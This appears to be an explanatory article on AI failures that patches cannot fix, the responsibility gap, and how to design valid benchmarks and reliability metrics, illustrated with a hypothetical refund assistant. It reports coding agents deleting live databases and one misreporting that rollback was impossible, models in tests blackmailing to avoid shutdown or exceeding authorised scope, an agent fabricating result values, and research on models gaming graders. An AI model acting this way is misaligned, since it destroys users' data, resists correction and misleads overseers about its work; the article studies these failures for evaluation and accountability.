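# Benchmarks and accountability for AI failures that cannot be patched

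## Why some AI failures cannot be patched

Benchmarks and accountability are two ways to manage AI failures that developers cannot fix as they would a software bug. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems and estimate how often and how badly they fail. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and it determines who must answer for the failures that still occur.

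The need for both comes from how developers make these systems. A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line. When it goes wrong, she can trace the fault to particular lines, change them, and add a regression test, which checks after every later change that the fault has not returned. This kind of repair is a direct patch, a change that removes the known cause of a failure and leaves other behaviour as it was. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias argued that we rightly hold programmers responsible for ordinary software because they can find and fix its errors in this way.

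A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs resemble the training examples or score well with a grader. Each answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects many answers. A developer who finds a wrong answer therefore has no faulty line of code to correct, and changing the weights to fix that answer may alter others. Matthias observed that the only way to learn what a neural network holds is to give it test inputs and examine the outputs. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what happens inside these networks, but not well enough to make repairs routine. A regression test is also much less useful here, because it can show that the model now answers the old question correctly,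 but not that it will do so when a customer phrases the question differently.

### What developers do instead

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company tried to repair one failure. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined. The habit also appeared in conversations where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and retired the personality. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added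 an instruction against it in its coding tool.

The case is harmless, but it illustrates most of the substitutes for a patch and their limits. Retraining makes a behaviour less likely, but it may disturb other behaviour and comes too late for a model already in training or in use. Filtering works only on material that somebody has learned to recognise. OpenAI's staff had to discover that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were related tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. An instruction leaves the tendency in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

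Developers can also restrict the tools that a model may use, which prevents one kind of damage without changing the model. The last resort is to withdraw the system, which ends both its failures and its usefulness. Even then, a successor may have the same fault. For example, GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Withdrawal is the only remedy for some systems, because the task they were built for is impossible. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) classifies AI failures based on 283 reported cases and gives impossible tasks their own category, which includes inferring personal characteristics from physical appearance.

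### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People call AI failures unpredictable for several different reasons, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a shop (the deployer) puts a refund assistant on its website, using a language model from an outside company (the developer). The assistant answers customers, grants or refuses refunds under the shop's written policy, and handles a million conversations a year.

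An AI system may behave differently on identical runs. A customer with a valid claim could get a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday for exactly the same message, because language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. The system may also respond differently when a request is reworded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly and fails on "end my plan". Testers can easily find both kinds of variation by repeating and rephrasing the test questions, which a single pass through a benchmark does not do.

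A failure can also be hard to detect because it is rare, even when the shop knows what to look for. Suppose the refund assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation out of 100,000. The shop should expect about ten such disclosures a year, but a test of 1,000 realistic conversations has a 99% chance of showing none.

Other failures are new in kind, and no one has written a test for them because no one has thought of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that failures escape assessment before release because of emergent behaviours, adversarial attacks and uses that the developer did not anticipate. Repeating existing tests will not find these failures, so someone has to search for them or notice them once the system is in use.

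### Replit and New York City

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, and it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then said that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's own introductory documentation described the rollback function. The agent also produced an apology saying it had "panicked", but this is more output from the same model and is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

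Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. In its account of the episode, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, had named the agent's direct access to live data as its biggest problem. Replit's documentation now says that work in development does not directly modify live data. This separation is close to a direct patch, but it patches the software around the model. It closed the agent's route to the data without changing whatever in the model had produced the command.

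The same kind of failure occurred elsewhere in April 2026, when the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The hosting company's interface let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume. No one could have predicted the day either agent would delete a database, but it was much easier to foresee that an agent with permission to delete might do so.

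New York City's business chatbot failed in a more ordinary way. The city launched it in October 2023 to give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. Five months later, reporters asked it simple questions for an investigation since republished as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). According to its answers, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take their workers' tips and restaurants could refuse cash. City or other law forbids all of this, with narrow exceptions. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question got the wrong one. These errors were neither rare nor new in kind, and a short test on well-known city rules would have exposed them before launch.

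The city tried to repair the chatbot. "We're gonna fix them," Mayor Eric Adams said of the problems, as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city added a prominent warning against using the responses as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. When the magazine Entrepreneur tried it that week, some of the answers criticised in the press had been corrected, but the chatbot answered a new question about the minimum wage with a wrong figure, $15 an hour. The city also appears to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and that the city had taken it down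 by 4 February 2026.

Both episodes are incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Definitions vary across laws and databases. Sidhu and colleagues found that some require actual harm, while others include events that could have caused it.

### How far training can repair a model

"Cannot be patched" is too strong a description of some behaviours. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic had earlier placed models in fictional dilemmas where, for instance, blackmailing an engineer would save the model from being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such conduct away. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 example conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also gave ethical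 reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. OpenAI's figures from September 2026 show a larger drop in a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor did so in none of the cases.

These numbers prove less when the training closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can remove the symptom without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet in situations far from its training material it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. It achieved the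 same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much material, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. This is a real repair that extends beyond the cases anyone had listed, but it lowers the failure rate without removing a known cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further kinds of failure in models from several companies, found by searching simulated workplaces for new problems.

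OpenAI also combined retraining with other safeguards after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some of its training for two weeks to add isolation, network controls and monitoring, along with more alignment training. Its scope test grew out of the same incident.

### The responsibility gap

If developers can lower a failure rate but cannot guarantee that it reaches zero, some harm will occur that no one specifically intended or foresaw. Matthias asked whether anyone is responsible for such harm. To hold a person responsible, he wrote, is to expect her to be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or to think that others may rightly resent, blame or praise her. Liability is a legal duty to make good a harm, and the law can impose it even on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Matthias mostly treated responsibility and liability together.

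Matthias argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias then imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer built the learning procedure correctly but could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Neither had enough control to be responsible, and society will not give up such machines. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

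Part of this argument fits current systems imperfectly, because many language models stop learning once they are on sale. The rest depends only on the makers being unable to foresee particular outputs, and they still can't.

The main reply is that people still choose to deploy these systems. The lift company could not control where a particular lift stood on a particular afternoon, but it chose to sell lifts that learn. Matthias anticipated this reply. In a footnote he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he called that "a different point" and added that there might be no safe alternative to sell. In another footnote he dismissed statistics as no help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against error.

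That dismissal seems too quick. A manager who knows a system's failure rate and goes ahead has made a decision that she can explain and others can judge, even though the rate does not identify which customer will suffer. New York's officials knew from March 2024 what sort of errors their chatbot made, and the city kept it online for almost two more years. We can ask them why without assuming that they foresaw any particular answer. This argument is weaker for new kinds of failure, where we can fault the deployer at most for going ahead knowing little. It also does not settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer who each made some of the choices. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023), two decades later, that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

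The shop with the refund assistant still has work to do, in roughly this order. Before launch, it has to decide which conversations to test, check that the test measures what matters, measure how consistently the assistant performs, and estimate how often failures too rare to appear in testing will occur. It also has to agree with the developer on who is responsible for what, and decide which test results would stop the launch. Once customers are using the assistant, someone has to record and investigate failures and report them where the law requires. The choice of liability rule and insurance determines who pays for the harm.

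## Deciding what to test and checking that the test is valid

A test result is useful only if it can change a decision, so the first step is to name that decision. Suppose the shop is deciding whether to let the invented refund assistant issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. A general benchmark of mathematics or coding might help the shop choose between two models, but a high score is weak evidence that the assistant will pay the right customer the right amount under this shop's policy. If the assistant only answered questions about the policy, the shop would need different test conversations and could ignore payment errors.

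The second step is to list the outcomes that the shop would find unacceptable and grade them by severity. It should do this before anyone sees a result, because it is tempting to call a failure minor once the preferred system has committed it. An invented list for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Unacceptable outcome | Severity | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals another customer's details | High | Every message it sent |
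| It pays someone who has not proved their identity | High | Whether the identity check came before the payment |
| It refuses a valid claim or pays the wrong amount | Medium | The payment record after the conversation |
| It changes part of the order that the customer did not mention | Medium | The whole order record, before and after |
| It passes an easy case to staff | Low | The log of handovers |

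Rabanser and colleagues used a comparable list to study agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. They looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to bypass the policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. They weighted low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On such a scale, four needless handovers count as much as one leaked address, which few shops would accept. They also kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The shop should likewise report its high-severity failures separately.

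Some of these outcomes can occur while the assistant does exactly what the customer asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks with traps of this kind. In one, a user asks an agent to move a meeting to 11am, but the meeting includes outside partners, and the agent may send them invitations the user never authorised. A tester who checked only the meeting's new time would count this as a success.

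The third step is to sample test conversations from real use. The shop already has years of emails and chats between customers and staff. It can remove the personal details, draw some conversations at random, and draw extra ones from important but rare categories, such as gifts, damaged goods and disputed deliveries. For every claim the assistant should refuse, it helps to include a similar one it should grant.

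Once an assistant is running, its own records can be used to make tests. *TraceDance* (2026) describes an automated system that finds moments in recordings where an agent behaved badly, cuts the recording at that point and has other models continue from there. In one recording, an error message listed three fixes, and the agent tried none of them and got the same error again. A text-matching rule had flagged this moment for the wrong reason, because it failed to recognise a setting written in a slightly different form. A language model then reviewed the recording and confirmed the failure on other grounds. Automatic filters like this rule can find candidates, but the candidates need a more careful check. A collection of past failures cannot show how common those failures are, so the shop still needs its random sample. Neither source covers everything, since people may write to a machine differently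 from how they wrote to staff.

### Construct validity

Even a representative sample may not measure what the shop cares about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to justify tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. If every test customer is polite and supplies an order number, a high score may mostly reflect the assistant's ability to look up order numbers. The shop would be wrong to conclude that the assistant "handles refunds correctly".

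Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give a similar example from mathematics. Writers of no-calculator exams choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam therefore does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Their review examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. From 46,114 articles at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they picked out 2,189 by keyword, used a language model to narrow these to 522, and had 29 expert reviewers choose and assess the final 445. Almost all the articles had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew any of their items at random.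 Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These figures describe what benchmark makers reported, and a test may be valid even if nobody wrote down why. The reviewers' judgements also varied. On the 46 articles that two of them assessed, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, the figure for statistical tests is hard to excuse, because without such a test a reader cannot tell whether the top-ranked model is better than the others or scored higher by chance.

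Bean and colleagues recommend writing a precise definition, stating what it leaves out and measuring its parts separately. For the refund assistant, the parts could be finding the right order, checking identity, applying the policy and paying the correct amount. With only a single score, the shop could miss that the assistant applies the policy perfectly but to the wrong order. The shop can also compare the scores with other evidence, such as experienced staff's opinions of the same conversations and, after launch, customer complaints. Complaints will miss most overpayments, however, because customers rarely complain about receiving too much money.

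### Scoring rules that reward the wrong behaviour

The fourth step is to settle the scoring rule, again before running the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for tests of agents. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the skill being tested, and a passing score should mean that the agent completed the task. The paper assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

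τ-bench shows how easily this happens. Some of its airline customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the booking as it was, but so does an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent which did nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

The shop can catch this by running two useless assistants through its test, one that never replies and one that refunds everybody. If either scores well, the shop needs to change the rule. The new rule could require the assistant to tell the customer when it refuses a refund and to give the right reason. Somebody must then judge the wording. If the shop uses another language model for this, it first has to check how often that model agrees with its staff.

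Scoring rules can also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", however small the chance of being right.

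A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their text gives 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) The model that is 30% sure can now expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, so it does better to say that it does not know. In general, a model with probability p of being right can expect

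p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the cautious model abstains, while the guessing model always answers and gets six right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
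|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

This proves which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues also identify other causes. For example, a model will tend to make errors about facts that appear only once in its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. A better scoring rule cannot supply the missing fact, although it can stop rewarding confident guesses.

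For the refund assistant, passing a case to staff is the equivalent of answering "I don't know." The shop can set the penalty for a wrong decision by asking how sure it would want a new employee to be before paying out $200 on their own. It also has to count needless handovers, because an assistant that handed every case to staff would never lose a point. The penalty works as intended only if the assistant can tell how likely it is to be right, which the shop has to measure separately.

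### Auditing the answer key

The fifth step is to check the answer key that testers will use to mark the assistant. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench for *SABER* and found errors that closely resemble the mistakes a refund assistant might make. In one task, the official answer was to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed. In a retail task, the official answer was to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbade.

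Drawing on this audit, Rabanser and colleagues count errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and use only the other 26. The number of faulty tasks depends on the standard applied. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 instructions lacked necessary detail. In one, a customer with two credit cards asked to pay with "the credit card", but the answer key accepted only one of them. They estimate that, because of these faults, even a perfect agent could score only about 70% on the airline tasks.

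Correcting the answers and filling in the instructions raised GPT-5's airline score from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. GPT-5 moved from last to first among the three models tested. The original gaps between the models were small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5's rise of more than 33 points is too large for chance to explain. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since repaired the tasks, and its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, attributes many of the repairs to outside audits.

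It is feasible to read 50 tasks by hand, but some benchmarks have thousands of questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a study from Stanford, therefore use the models' own results to find suspicious questions. People who report a model's average score usually assume that one number sums up its ability. If that is true, the chance that model i answers question j correctly should follow a simple formula:

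P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model has a better chance of answering each question correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to do better on any other. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right breaks this pattern, often because the question or its reference answer is faulty.

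Truong and colleagues calculated each question's average correlation with all the others, and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the most flaws, 42 of the 50 questions had real ones. In a school mathematics benchmark, the automatic grader had accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks. In a Thai exam, the scanning software had recorded the option "seven" as "three".

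This method needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, which is far more than the shop will have. The method also cannot flag a question on which every model gets the same mark, because there is no variation to compare. It may also flag sound questions if a test measures more than one quality. For example, a generous refund assistant will do well on valid claims and badly on invalid ones, while a strict assistant will do the opposite. Results on the two kinds of claim could then be negatively correlated even if every answer in the key is right.

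The shop would do better to have two experienced employees separately work out each answer from the written policy, without seeing the answer key. Where they disagree, either the test conversation or the policy is unclear, and either is worth fixing. This will not catch every error. BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation and then expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in it. The paper's AI-based checker found more of them than human experts had in earlier work.

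After a trial run, the shop should recheck the tasks that every system failed. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, changed 28 of its tasks in May 2026. In one, the instructions specified a query in one database language, but the tests required another. After the changes, no task remained that every agent failed. Rechecking only failures will reveal answer keys that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient, so the shop should also recheck some of the conversations that its assistant passed. Many of these corrections to Terminal-Bench began with reports from users, who could find the faults because the tasks were public.

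### Leaks, tuning and models that respond to the grader

Public tasks can also end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then repeat a memorised answer, and its score will overstate how well it would do on a new case. Bean and colleagues warn that contamination is more likely when a benchmark reuses old exams or datasets. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In one run reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a task's result in the benchmark's own dataset online, and noted that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

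The usual remedies are to keep the test private, block the agent's access to the answers and generate fresh versions of each task. For example, the shop could change the names, dates and prices in its conversations before every round of testing. But outsiders cannot audit a private test, and blocking the internet makes a test less realistic for an agent that will need the internet in its work. Fresh versions with new names still have the same structure, so a model may still learn the pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore uses the 47 templates behind its 201 tasks as the unit for its statistics.

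A score can also lose its meaning without any leak, because people tune the system to raise it. If the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions after every test and keeps the version that scores best, then after 20 rounds the instructions may suit the test conversations but work no better in others. Training on near-copies of a test, as described earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a stronger version of the same problem. The shop can set aside a second group of conversations that nobody uses for tuning and run them only when it is ready to decide on the launch. This works only once or twice, because if the assistant fails and the shop revises it in response, the shop has used the second group for tuning too and needs new conversations.

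Some agents find shortcuts to a score on their own. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an agent that was supposed to reproduce a result by running a script but ran into errors and typed made-up values into the file instead. Reading records of agents' actions can expose such shortcuts, but it takes time and a reader may miss the subtle ones.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well in a test because it has inferred what the grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, the part of training that relies on a grader's scores, a model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Models of both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

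Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. This disagreement matters because a model that read only about the grader's preferences might reasonably assume that everyone else shared them.

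Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish without it. For the version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

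The late version's honesty evidently depended heavily on what it thought would earn a good score. An ordinary honesty test could have missed this, since a model that recognises such a test has an incentive to pass it. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. They are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may notice that someone has planted a belief.

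The shop cannot run this experiment itself unless it can retrain the model, so it would have to ask the developer for the results. It can still make its test conversations resemble real ones and, after launch, compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of live conversations. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the test scores. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the scores are valid, because a model that always expects to be graded would behave the same way in both.

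## Measuring consistency, robustness and calibration

Even a valid test gives the shop only an average if it runs each conversation once. A score of 90% could mean that the hypothetical refund assistant handles nine kinds of claim correctly every time and always gets the tenth wrong, in which case the shop can send that kind to staff. It could also mean that the assistant gets every kind of claim wrong one time in ten, so the shop can't safely leave any of them to it.

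Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised twelve metrics to reveal such differences. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge whether a machine is dependable, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Predictability means recognising when failure is likely, and safety, in the team's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. The team calls these four properties together reliability and separates them from accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and none covers deliberate attacks.

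### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester gives the agent the same task several times and records p, the share of attempts that succeed. The task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent passes half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always passes scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails. An even split scores 0.

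Suppose two agents attempt three tasks, with these chances of success:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.36 | 36% | 97% |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 1 | 67% | 67% |

Both agents have the same accuracy. Agent A's consistency scores on the three tasks are 1, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.36. Agent B scores 1 on every task because it does the same thing each time it repeats a task.

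The last two columns show how much the choice of metric can flatter an inconsistent agent. pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, while pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Given five attempts at each task, agent A scores much higher than agent B on pass@5 and much lower on pass^5. A programmer who can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works may reasonably care about pass@k. The refund assistant gets one attempt per customer, and the shop needs pass^k because it wants every customer with the same claim to get the right decision.

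High accuracy does not guarantee a high pass^k. If the assistant succeeds 90% of the time on a given claim, the chance that eight customers with that claim all get the right decision is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance that at least one of them gets the right decision is above 99.99%. The figure of 43% assumes that every kind of claim has the same 90% success rate. If the assistant always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, pass^8 is 90%. With an average of 90%, pass^8 can therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the shop has to repeat its tests to find out where in that range the assistant falls.

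Outcome consistency should be reported alongside accuracy, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low outcome consistency would have given early warning of the trouble with New York City's chatbot. But the chatbot answered the reporters' question about housing vouchers correctly in only one of eleven attempts, which gives a score of 0.67, fairly high for a chatbot that was usually wrong. Low accuracy would have been the clearer warning. The lowest possible score also depends on accuracy. It is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time overall and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

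Using only a few runs can also inflate the consistency score. An agent that is equally likely to pass or fail each run should score 0, but over five runs it will sometimes get four or five matching results by chance. Its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. An organization that can afford only a few runs should be wary of a middling score.

The Princeton team first calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, the original calculation used a variance formula meant for inferring a whole population from a small sample. This overstated the spread of pass-or-fail results and gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. With the corrected formula, an agent that passes a task four times out of five scores 0.36 for that task. The outcome consistency figures in the early preprint are therefore too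 low and are not comparable with the corrected ones.

Three more metrics describe how the agent works. Two of them cover its trajectory, the series of actions it takes. Suppose the refund assistant looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and then pays the refund, but on a second run it checks identity first. Distributional trajectory consistency compares how often each action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the score is 1. Sequence consistency is based on the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one series into the other. Here that is two replacements in three steps, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

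The shop would not mind that swap, but it would mind if the assistant paid before checking identity. Sequence consistency is 0.33 in both cases. A low score is a reason to read the run records, but the shop still needs a separate rule that identity is checked before payment.

The last of the three, resource consistency, covers resources such as time, money and calls to outside tools. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average of these ratios, so an average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request, which would be hard to budget for even if both answers were right.

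### Robustness

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions,

with a maximum of 1. If the assistant gets 80% of the original conversations right and 72% of reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

To test prompt robustness, the Princeton team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. To test environment robustness, they changed the format of the data and tools but not their content, for example by renaming fields and changing a flight time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. To test fault robustness, they made outside tools time out, return server errors or refuse connections.

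In these tests, a wrapper around the tools injected a fault into 20% of calls, but the outline of its code shows that it retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. By that outline, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how an agent copes when a payment service is down for an hour.

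A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. One of the team's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase already mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. The shop should have a person read its paraphrases and discard those that add hints or drop details such as the date of purchase.

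The ratio can also hide failures. If rewording breaks ten conversations and fixes ten others, accuracy stays the same and robustness is 1. An agent that fails nearly everything can also score well on robustness because it has little accuracy to lose. The shop can avoid both problems by comparing results conversation by conversation. It can also make the test harder in steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines τ-bench's pass^k with several levels of rewording and tool failure, which can show the point at which an agent starts to break down.

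### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant's ability to tell which cases to hand to staff depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A well-calibrated assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. An assistant with good discrimination gives higher confidence to the cases it gets right than to the cases it gets wrong.

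To measure calibration, the tester sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence. For each group b, the tester finds the gap between average confidence c̄ and actual accuracy ȳ, and weights it by the group's share of all N cases:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Statisticians call this share the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. With ties counted as half, uninformative confidence scores 0.5.

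The third predictability metric is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better:

Brier metric = 1 − average of (c − y)².

It rewards both abilities at once, and an agent gets its best expected result by stating what it really believes.

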